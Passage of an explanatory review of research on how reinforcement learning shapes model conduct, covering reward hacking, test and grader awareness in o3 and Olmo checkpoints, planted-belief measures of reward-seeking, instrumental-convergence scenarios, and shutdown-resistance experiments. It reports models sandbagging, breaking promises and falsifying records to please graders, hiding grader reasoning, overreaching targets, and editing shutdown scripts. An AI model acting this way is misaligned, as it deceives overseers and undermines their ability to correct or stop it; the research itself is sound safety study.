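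Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after imitating insecure code and trained it to imitate just 120 examples of secure code. Its misalignment rate fell to almost 0%. Training on good health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, though, some kinds of misbehaviour didn't fully return to their original levels. They tested the reversal only on fine-tuned GPT-4o, not on the o3-mini models trained by reinforcement learning.

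Standard questions can also miss misalignment that depends on context. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when asked to format its answers like computer code. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations worked much better than mixing the two, with misaligned answers in only 0.41% of cases under the coding format. These experiments all trained the model by imitation, not reinforcement learning, but they are a reason to be cautious when a model that has learned to cheat does well on standard questions.

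### Rewarding honesty and caution

If bad conduct can spread from one setting to others, good conduct might too. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They generated realistic conversations in twelve areas, including health, education, law, business and engineering. Each was built around one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risk. In one example, a user asks whether a medical study the model cited earlier is real. The written grading criteria reward the model for withdrawing the claim and keeping only what a reader can check.

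These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. A comparison model started from the same point and used the same computing power, but trained only on the standard mix. The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of deception, reward hacking, safety and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

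The researchers then trained a model in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, by 11.3 points on average. Its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, and its score for avoiding deception in its reasoning from 0.60 to 0.66. A third model, trained without any health or science conversations, still improved on health tests. Because the health-only run rewarded broad traits within a narrow subject, it is evidence that conduct transfers between subjects, rather than that practice at medicine makes a model honest.

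In another comparison, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the original training produced significant gains on seven. The choice of reward must therefore account for most of the effect.

The model also refused more often on the alignment tests, in 23.9% of responses compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the model trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers looked only at questions both models answered. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on 16 tests built from real users' data. These tests are harder to recognise as artificial, so part of the larger gains on the other tests may have come from the model detecting that it was being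 tested.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the good conduct. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the comparison model's average score on five health tests from 0.40 to 0.14, but lowered the score of the model trained on the traits only from 0.46 to 0.34. Both models responded about equally to a prompt encouraging good advice. Fine-tuning on harmful medical advice lowered the score on a general misalignment test by 0.08 for the model trained on the traits and by 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. This comparison doesn't show whether the protection came from training on the traits or whether any long run of reinforcement learning would give similar protection.

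### A character or a score

One explanation of these results is that the model infers what kind of character it is. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Cheating is more typical of some characters than others, so rewarding it would also strengthen the other traits of characters who tend to cheat. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work by Wang and colleagues, suggests predicting the effects of training by asking "What sort of person would excel at the task we're training on"?

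The other explanation is reward-seeking, in which the model learns to pursue a high score wherever it predicts that its output will be graded. Such a model needn't be malicious, and would behave well when it predicted that good behaviour would score highly.

| What to test | If the model infers a character | If the model pursues the score |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with nothing to win | Bad conduct appears there too | Little change |
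| Permission to cheat during training | Much less bad conduct elsewhere | Score-seeking elsewhere remains |
| New beliefs about what the grader rewards | Little effect on conduct | Conduct changes to match |
| Honesty rewarded in one subject | More honesty in other subjects | Honesty where it seems to earn reward |

The character explanation fits well with the effect of permission in Anthropic's experiment, the villain features, and the malicious answers that o3-mini gave to ordinary questions. The health-only run also supports it, because that model cheated less on coding tests it could pass only by cheating. A score-seeking model would have cheated more, unless it expected a penalty for cheating.

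Yudelson and Ivanov's results fit score pursuit better, because their models changed mainly where they could see or guess how to earn reward. Warning the models against cheating didn't increase misbehaviour, which the character explanation doesn't easily account for, since breaking an explicit moral rule to get a reward should suggest a worse character than cheating when there is no such rule. The models never mentioned the warning, so they may have learned to ignore it.

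*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests more directly whether models pursue high scores. It uses invented documents to change what a model believes the grader rewards, then measures whether the model acts accordingly. In GPT-OSS-120B, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33% before the model learned to reward hack and 86% after. This is good evidence that training that rewards cheating can make a model more attentive to graders in general.

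Both explanations can be true, perhaps of different models or of one model in different settings. Score pursuit is the more direct concern for broad agency, because it would be a goal that the model carries from task to task. A model with a bad character might only give cruel advice when asked a question, although Anthropic's model also attempted sabotage.

### When the grader is right

Training on correctly graded science problems may cause neither effect. Under the character explanation, someone who excels at hard physics problems is knowledgeable, careful and persistent, and none of these traits suggests bad intentions. They would also fit the working habits that spread after training on office and coding tasks. Wang and colleagues' models didn't become misaligned when rewarded for accurate answers, and neither did Jose and Stastny's models once the researchers had repaired the faults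 in their coding environment.

Score-seeking is harder to rule out. When a grader is always right, aiming for the correct answer and aiming for a high score receive the same reward, as with the hidden tests in the coding study. Such a grader gives score-seeking no advantage, but it doesn't remove it either.

Faulty tasks favor cheating over honest solutions. Suppose the tests for a coding problem are wrong, so every honest attempt fails and only a cheat can pass. GRPO makes no update when every attempt in a group fails, but it strongly reinforces a lone success, so cheating can quickly become common on such problems even if it is rare at first.

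Such faults are common enough that developers now plan for them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during one training run, even though the developers had audited the environments beforehand. One public set of coding tasks revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct repair in the software's version history. Some tasks had no problem statement. The count covers fixes for ordinary bugs as well as for chances to cheat, and it doesn't show what share of tasks was affected.

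*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes leaked solutions as a recurring problem in software repair. For example, a model that has to fix a bug can install a newer version of the software and read the fix there. Before training, the developers had a separate agent search the environments for exploits, closed the ones it found, and repeated this until it found no more. A model that becomes more capable during training may still find exploits that this agent missed.

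Nobody has established how many faulty tasks it takes to change a model's wider conduct through reinforcement learning. In Wang and colleagues' imitation experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad, but the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. A model that only writes the final answer to a maths problem has fewer ways to cheat than one that can edit files and use the internet. The risk is greater in research on open questions because the grader has no known answer to compare with and may reward a convincing but wrong one.

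## Awareness of tests and graders over the course of training

The clearest cases of models pursuing a high score came from training that rewarded cheating. Researchers have also looked for this tendency in a commercial training run that was not designed to reward cheating. Two studies compare early and late checkpoints from OpenAI's training of o3, a reasoning model released in 2025.

Two checkpoints of one run share the same size, pretraining text and much else that differs between two companies' models, so a real change between them must come from the training in between. But the comparison can't identify which part of that training caused the change, because there is no second run with different tasks. OpenAI calls the training between the checkpoints "capabilities-focused". It came before any safety training and covered diverse tasks, not just science, in a mix that OpenAI hasn't published.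 A change during this training therefore shows what broad training for ability can do, but not what training on mathematics or chemistry alone would do.

### Mentions of tests and graders in o3's reasoning

Before answering, o3 writes out reasoning that its developers can read. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) gave OpenAI's checkpoints a set of alignment tests, which are invented situations where a model has some reason to behave badly. In one, the model is given an impossible software task and can falsely report that it has finished. In another, it must record measurements that exceed a required limit, and can falsify them to avoid a penalty.

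The share of attempts in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though its training included no such tests. The same measure stayed at zero on OpenAI's internal tests of difficult engineering work, so the model hadn't just learned to repeat a phrase everywhere.

Metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight beyond the task as described, increased on both kinds of test. A model can metagame without believing that it is being tested, and its beliefs about its grader can be wrong. In the impossible software task, for example, a late checkpoint considered whether hidden tests would detect its workaround. In another task, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, but decided to obey after reasoning that someone could see if it had. A model that obeys for this reason may disobey when it thinks it is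 unobserved.

In the test about falsified records, metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. The model also reasoned more often about "reward" and more often searched its surroundings for a grading program.

The increase depended on the model's incentives. In one test, the model answers questions after learning that a score above a threshold will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to do badly on purpose. In this version, the model mentioned being tested more often as the run went on. This increase did not occur when the researchers reversed the rule so that a low score would block deployment. The model seems to have thought about testing mainly when it was unclear which behaviour would benefit it.

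Schoen and Nitishinskaya also asked checkpoints to judge whether records of earlier conversations came from tests or from real use. Late checkpoints were not significantly better at this than early ones. The model's tendency to think about tests probably changed during training, rather than its ability to recognise them.

The effect on the model's behavior was much less clear. In one test, the model gives private answers to a survey about possible upgrades, then prepares a copy for a safety board that will refuse the upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. The rate of misbehavior on this test rose and fell during the run, with no significant net change. On many of the other tests, the rate stayed high or rose. The researchers found no malicious persona, and no misaligned answers on two sets of questions from the earlier work on emergent misalignment. Successful reward hacking also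 remained very rare in the training tasks, so a model can become preoccupied with its grader without first learning to cheat.

Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the last checkpoint of this run and the released o3, metagaming in the impossible software task fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the test that rewards doing badly, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the test about records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet say whether the model had become honest in the records test or had only stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

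### An open model with a published training record

Outsiders can check what went into each stage of the Olmo models' training. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute compared the 32-billion-weight reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. The two share their pretraining and all their later training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. It mentioned being tested roughly twice as often as Olmo 3.

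*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* (2026) follows this up by giving checkpoints from every training stage the same 444 harmful requests, eight times each. At the end of pretraining, only about 1% of responses mentioned a test. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate substantially, and training on preferred responses then cut it sharply. RLVR raised it again, by a factor of about 1.5 on average and 2 to 2.5 on the most realistic requests.

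*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 1,000 prompts from an honesty test instead. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed any sign the model thought it was being tested.

| Stage just completed | Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | Olmo 3, 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preferred responses | 2.5 | 3.8 |
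| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 | 6.1 |

The two studies agree that reinforcement learning raises the rate, but they disagree about training on preferred responses, which lowered it only in the smaller model here. But nearly all the signs in the table are weak. In the final 32-billion-weight model, 5.97% of responses contained a weak or ambiguous sign, and only 0.13% contained a stronger one. Some of the statements in the tracing study are also open to doubt, because a reader commenting on it found flagged passages in which the model suspected a user of testing its limits, which is different from suspecting that a developer is evaluating it.

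Mentions of possible tests increased during supervised fine-tuning because Olmo learned to imitate responses written by DeepSeek-R1. In a sample of 6,735 safety prompts, 21% of those responses mentioned a possible test. Reinforcement learning then made the habit more common, which fits the idea that it mostly strengthens what a model already does. This doesn't show that practice at mathematics caused the further increase, since Olmo's reinforcement learning also covered other kinds of task. Running the same tests on Olmo's separate maths-only run would give better evidence about the effect of mathematics.

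### Why reading the reasoning is not enough

Counting such statements is a poor way to find out whether recognizing a possible test affects a model's behavior. Recognition might change the behavior even if the model never mentions a test, and the statements it does write might have no effect on what it does.

Heidari and colleagues searched six open models for a pattern of internal activity that separates real users' messages from test questions. At each model's best layer, the pattern correctly distinguished a real message from a test question in more than 70% of pairs. In Olmo, the pattern was present before any fine-tuning. But it hardly predicted which prompts would lead the model to mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. Real messages and test questions also differ in style and subject, so the pattern may partly reflect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*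 (2026) likewise reports that scores from six ways of measuring test awareness are barely correlated.

*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes an experiment in which researchers added statements about being tested to the reasoning of eight open models, or removed them, and then let the models continue. The models' answers changed only a little. This could mean that test awareness has little influence, or that it influences answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that the second explanation is possible. They trained models to add a certain kind of label to their code more often in tests than in real use. When they suppressed every detectable mention of testing in the reasoning, one model still used the labels 7 points more often in tests, and a smaller model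 used them 65 points more often.

To establish a cause, researchers need to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Axel Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They began with choices that have no right answer, such as whether to build a list in the programming language Python with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. They then followed four steps:

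1. They had a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and style guides, in which the automatic grader prefers comprehensions, and as many in which users prefer loops.
2. They trained one copy of the model under study on all of these documents.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference, and counted the comprehensions.

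The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = share of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't − share when users want them and the grader doesn't

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both. It was 29 points for GPT-OSS-120B and 83 points for a copy that had learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against European Union law. The earlier figures of 33 and 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B are averages over all three comparisons. For Kimi K2.5, the average rose only from 2 to 15 points after the model learned to cheat.

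The method needs two parties with conflicting wishes because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early trial, a model that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law preferred comprehensions and concluded that the leadership would want them too. Similarly, a model that knows only that the grader likes comprehensions may use them because it assumes that users like them as well. It can't satisfy both if it believes that users want the opposite.

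The two copies start from the same checkpoint and read the same amount of text, which describes what each party wants but never how an AI behaves. If they then write different code, the cause is very likely their different beliefs, whatever they write in their reasoning. The researchers tested this method on three copies of GPT-OSS-120B that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for two of the copies, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already leaned that way.

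### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of the o3 run, with 36 newly trained copies of each and 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the pull towards the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. In the main test, the model needs a restricted tool to do its work, but a supervisor grants the necessary rights only if the model promises never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

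| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For their averages, the researchers compare odds because percentages can understate a change when a rate is close to 0% or 100%. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. The late checkpoint also responded far more than the early one in the test about falsified records.

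In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run its tests and fail an unfinished task. It made the promise and then broke it by using the tool. So, at least in that attempt, it wasn't confused about what its developers wanted.

### Doubts about the o3 result

Reading the documents made both copies more honest at the early checkpoint. Even the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke the promise much less often than the model had before reading any documents. The researchers suspect that thousands of documents about honesty brought the subject to mind. Both copies read about honesty, so this effect doesn't explain the gap between them. At the late checkpoint, the model already broke most of its promises before reading the documents, so they didn't turn an honest model into a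 dishonest one. The copy that believed the grader rewards finishing still broke 87% of its promises, close to the original rate, while the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty largely stopped.

The growth of the gap also varied between tasks. In the coding-style experiments, it was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but not on moral dilemmas or more realistic programming exercises. On the moral dilemmas, the researchers estimated only a 17% probability that the grader's pull had grown relative to that of users. Ten further sets of tasks gave 30 comparisons between the grader and another party, and in 20 of them the probability that the gap had grown exceeded 95%. In one comparison that didn't involve the grader, the gap between users and EU law probably grew too (98%), though by much less.

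Late checkpoints might simply be better at using what they had read. In the longest responses to the ten further sets of tasks, the late checkpoint mentioned the documents' claims about 11% of the time and the early one about 1%. When the researchers counted only responses that recalled the claims correctly, the pull towards the grader still grew on average. But that filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses on any of the ten sets, so the check is weak.

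In another group of tests, the prompt includes information about the grader. For example, it might request an odd number but note that the grader rewards even ones. The early and late checkpoints hardly differed on these tests. Both reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of attempts and acted to meet its criteria in 39–42%. The early checkpoint was therefore already willing to follow the grader's criteria when the prompt included them. Later training mainly increased the influence of beliefs about the grader that the prompt did not supply.

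All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short tasks. The reward-hacking versions of GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 show that the method works on other models, but their training rewarded cheating, whereas successful cheating was rare in the o3 run. The o3 results are good evidence that reinforcement learning to improve a model's abilities can make its behavior depend more on what it thinks a grader wants, but weaker evidence about how often this happens.

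### Test awareness in the models of 2026

Most published figures for newer models describe the finished system, so they don't show which stage of training is responsible. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an exception. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that the model's internal activity differs between environments that are easy to cheat in and ones that are not. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. When Anthropic weakened the activity that represents the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This suggests the o3 results are not specific to one company's model.

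In June 2026, Anthropic described the related Claude Mythos 5's rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized". According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same document, the model had hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments with a high risk of cheating, and 6% of episodes were actively exploitative. The figure falls to about 3% in real use. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance in its caveats, but not the code itself. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much more written test awareness than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour.

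How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that leading models almost never mentioned it in the paper's environments. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a new model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

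OpenAI's recent models show why an evaluator might do that. Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol engaged in more written metagaming than GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's documentation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test, and the company then built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* (2026) objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts at a test of this kind, which used a forbidden shortcut as bait. Astra's score of zero might therefore reflect either better conduct or recognition of the bait. OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*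 (2026) to add that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh such a result alongside the findings on test awareness.

Newer models can also spot tests of reward-seeking. When GPT-5.5 saw a conflict between users' wishes and a grader's criteria, it treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users would want. Researchers plant beliefs through training documents to avoid this problem, and so far the method seems to work. Højmark and colleagues scanned about 80,000 responses and confirmed only one in which a model suspected that the planted information was false. But the scan could find only doubts that a model had written down, and the researchers aren't sure that the method will work on more capable models.

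### A score at the end of each task

These findings concern two of the four parts of agency: situational awareness and pursuit of a score across settings. o3 became more inclined to think about tests and oversight, but not measurably better at telling tests from real use. The late checkpoint adjusted its quotation marks, promises and reports to suit the same supposed grader. This behavior is broader than the persistence at assigned goals that models showed after training on office work and coding.

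A model can pursue the score at the end of each task, though, without having any goal for what happens afterwards. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Both kinds would break the promise if they expected the grader to reward doing so, so the experiment can't distinguish them.

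The released o3 showed a hint of the second kind. It underperformed on purpose in about a tenth of attempts when a high score would have blocked its deployment, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for its deployment or abilities were at least part of the reason. But a model that expected the test to reward underperformance could have done the same. A better test would offer the model something that outlasts the task, such as continued operation, in exchange for a lower score.

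## Power-seeking and shutdown resistance over the course of training

If rewarding correct answers produces instrumental behaviour, models should try more often to gain resources or avoid shutdown as training goes on. Researchers have looked for this by asking models what they would do in invented situations and by giving them a real opportunity to act.

### Seventy-six invented situations

Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval in 2025. Its 76 scenarios test models for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of themselves, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes what it would do, and another model judges whether the response shows the behaviour. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to describe its plans,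 including steps that people might not notice at once.

He et al. compared models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, with models whose rewards came from human preferences. The directly trained models showed more instrumental behaviour. But a reading group's review, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025), points out that only one pair of models was clearly matched, DeepSeek-R1 and the DeepSeek-V3 model it was built from. The reviewers also object that some prompts encourage the behaviour they are supposed to detect.

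A model can score high without being trained on checkable answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *InstrumentalEval*, a public version of the test, reports a score of 53.9% for GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge. It scored 95% on scenarios about evading shutdown and zero on those about deception. To find out what reinforcement learning adds, we need to compare a model with earlier versions of itself.

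### Sixteen checkpoints of one model

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) made this comparison with the 7-billion-weight reasoning version of Olmo 3. They gave the same 76 scenarios to 16 checkpoints, with GPT-4o as the main judge. The first checkpoint came after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the second after preference training, which makes the better of two responses more likely relative to the worse one. The other 14 came from RLVR. The table shows half of the checkpoints.

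| Checkpoint | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 50 | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| RLVR step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| RLVR step 450 | 27 of 76 | 35.5% |
| RLVR step 800 | 17 of 76 | 22.4% |
| RLVR step 1,375 | 13 of 76 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

Every checkpoint faced the same scenarios, so we can count how many changed. Between SFT and the final model, the behaviour disappeared from 13 scenarios and appeared in 3. If training had no effect, each of these 16 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02).

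Alparslan and colleagues instead tested the judge's scores, which run from 0 to 1. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for two tests, but the body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same tests. All four p-values support a fall in the scores. Both tests checked only for a fall, whereas the coin-toss calculation also allows for a rise.

The evidence that the behaviour became more common early in RLVR is weaker than it looks. Between SFT and step 200, 22 scenarios gained the behaviour and 6 lost it (p of about 0.004). But step 200 had the highest rate of all the RLVR checkpoints, and correcting for selecting the highest checkpoint raises p to about 0.05. Most of the increase also came during preference training, before RLVR began. At the other RLVR checkpoints up to step 450, the rate stayed between 34% and 41%, close to its level after preference training.

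RLVR started from the preference-trained model, so that model is the fairest baseline for measuring RLVR's effect. The number of scenarios fell from 29 at that checkpoint to 9 after RLVR. The paper doesn't list the individual changes between the two checkpoints, but even in the least favourable case, where none of the final 9 was among the original 29, p would be about 0.002. The later fall is therefore much better supported than the early rise.

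The larger Olmo model, with 32 billion weights, also had a lower rate at the end of training than after SFT (22.4% compared with 35.5%). The behaviour disappeared in 17 scenarios and appeared in 7 (p ≈ 0.06). Alparslan and colleagues tested no checkpoints between these two, so we don't know whether the larger model's rate also rose and then fell.

### Doubts about the measurement

Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge the same responses. On average, it agreed with GPT-4o on 68.8% of them. Agreement was lowest at step 200 (55.3%) and highest for the final model (88.2%).

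The high agreement at the end is less reassuring than it seems. At 10 of the 16 checkpoints, the agreement rate is exactly 100% minus the rate of instrumental behaviour that GPT-4o found. After SFT, for example, GPT-4o found the behaviour in 25% of responses and the judges agreed on 75%. The simplest explanation is that Gemini found almost no instrumental behaviour at any checkpoint. In that case, agreement rose only because GPT-4o found less of it, and the reported rise and fall in instrumental behaviour depends on GPT-4o's judgement alone.

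The 1,024-token limit on responses is another possible problem, because the Olmo reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. If late checkpoints reason for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before they reached a plan. The rate would then fall without any change in what the model would eventually propose. Alparslan and colleagues don't rule this out, because they don't report how many responses reached the limit.

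They checked whether the fall could be due to the wording of the scenarios, some of which use openly harmful language. Wording explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and adjusting for a simple measure of harmful framing did not change the gap between SFT and the final model. The wording was also the same at every checkpoint, so it can't explain the fall by itself.

Models can still become more or less sensitive to wording during training, and instructions strongly affect scores on this test. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) added a short passage to the end of each of the 76 scenarios. One version encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act, and another forbade deception, resisting shutdown and similar conduct. The rate for Qwen3-30B Instruct was 81.7% with the first passage and 2.8% with the second. A model that becomes slightly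 more cautious, or slightly better at guessing what a user would approve of, could therefore score much lower without losing any underlying goal.

### Whether a narrow reward narrows behaviour

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that RLVR may narrow a model's behaviour. A program that checks a maths answer gives no direct reward for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. As training makes the rewarded patterns of reasoning more likely, instrumental responses could become rarer. They add that the model may keep the internal tendencies behind those responses but express them less often.

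This explanation fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses what it already has. But Olmo's reinforcement learning also rewarded the model for following instructions and conversing well, which could have taught it to give more acceptable answers. If the checking programs caused the fall, the rate should also fall in Olmo's separate maths-only run.

A model that writes a modest plan may behave differently when it has the tools to finish a task. In OpenAI's o3 run, misconduct showed no significant net change on a power-seeking test in which the model takes actions.

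### A maths quiz with a shutdown script

The best-known tests of shutdown resistance that let models act come from Palisade Research, a nonprofit. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there gave 13 models a series of easy maths problems, which the models fetched by running a command. Partway through, the models saw a message that running the command again would shut the machine down. A model counted as resisting if it got around the shutdown, for instance by editing the shutdown script, and went on to answer later problems.

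*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88–95% of attempts. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction specified allowing shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Its rate fell to 2% only when the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

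*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025), a reply from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues that the models were mostly unsure which of two instructions to follow. Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each set of instructions. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down.

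| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that this takes priority over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| Also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |

The first figure, 93%, counts the times Gemini saved its answers or looked at a file, as well as the times it sabotaged the shutdown. Some of the failures in the second row happened because the model mistakenly thought it could accept the shutdown by doing nothing. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 attempts each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown message came after they had submitted their answers.

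In 33% of the attempts where Gemini received no advance warning and failed to comply, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The share was 89% among the much smaller number of failures after a warning. The researchers compare the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game might assume that this is another puzzle.

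BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week project, repeated Palisade's test on o4-mini using the original code. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 attempts despite an instruction to allow it, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's test. It never resisted in another 100 attempts with instructions modelled on DeepMind's, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The reply explains the results for these models well, but neither DeepMind nor BlueDot tested Grok 4, which resisted most persistently. DeepMind's researchers also found that, even in their own environment, Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs. Compliance therefore depends on details of wording that an ordinary user is unlikely to get entirely right.

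### What a clearer instruction proves

A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post objected that obedience to a clear instruction doesn't show that instrumental reasoning is absent. A model might work out that shutdown would keep it from finishing its task, and try to avoid being shut down unless told not to. Developers can't list every harmful shortcut in the prompt, and the commenter expected longer training on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning.

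One of the researchers replied that it matters where the goal comes from. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, the prompt can also set limits that take priority over the goal. A model that carries its goal from one setting to the next would be much harder to control. The reader thought the goal's source mattered less, because a model that works out in each new task that staying on is useful will resist shutdown in all of them.

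The experiments support the researcher on the narrower point. The models stopped resisting once they had finished the task, which is hard to explain if they valued staying on for its own sake. Palisade's researchers also attribute much of the resistance to a drive to complete tasks rather than to survive. But training on long tasks could strengthen that drive, and it would be enough to cause harm if an agent's instructions left out an important limit.

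### Requests to stop in the middle of real work

The maths quiz is small and artificial, so later studies have used more realistic tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) took recordings of agents working on software, cut each off at a chosen point, and inserted a request to stop. It tested seven recent models in 63,000 trials. It let the model check a digital signature to remove doubt about who had sent the request.

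With the signature check available, the models failed to comply with stop requests in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work) and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The researchers also ran the two benchmarks without the check. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2. Its last column comes from a separate test with a false stop request planted in a file or query result, where stopping was the wrong response.

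| Model | Didn't comply, signature check | Didn't comply, no check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

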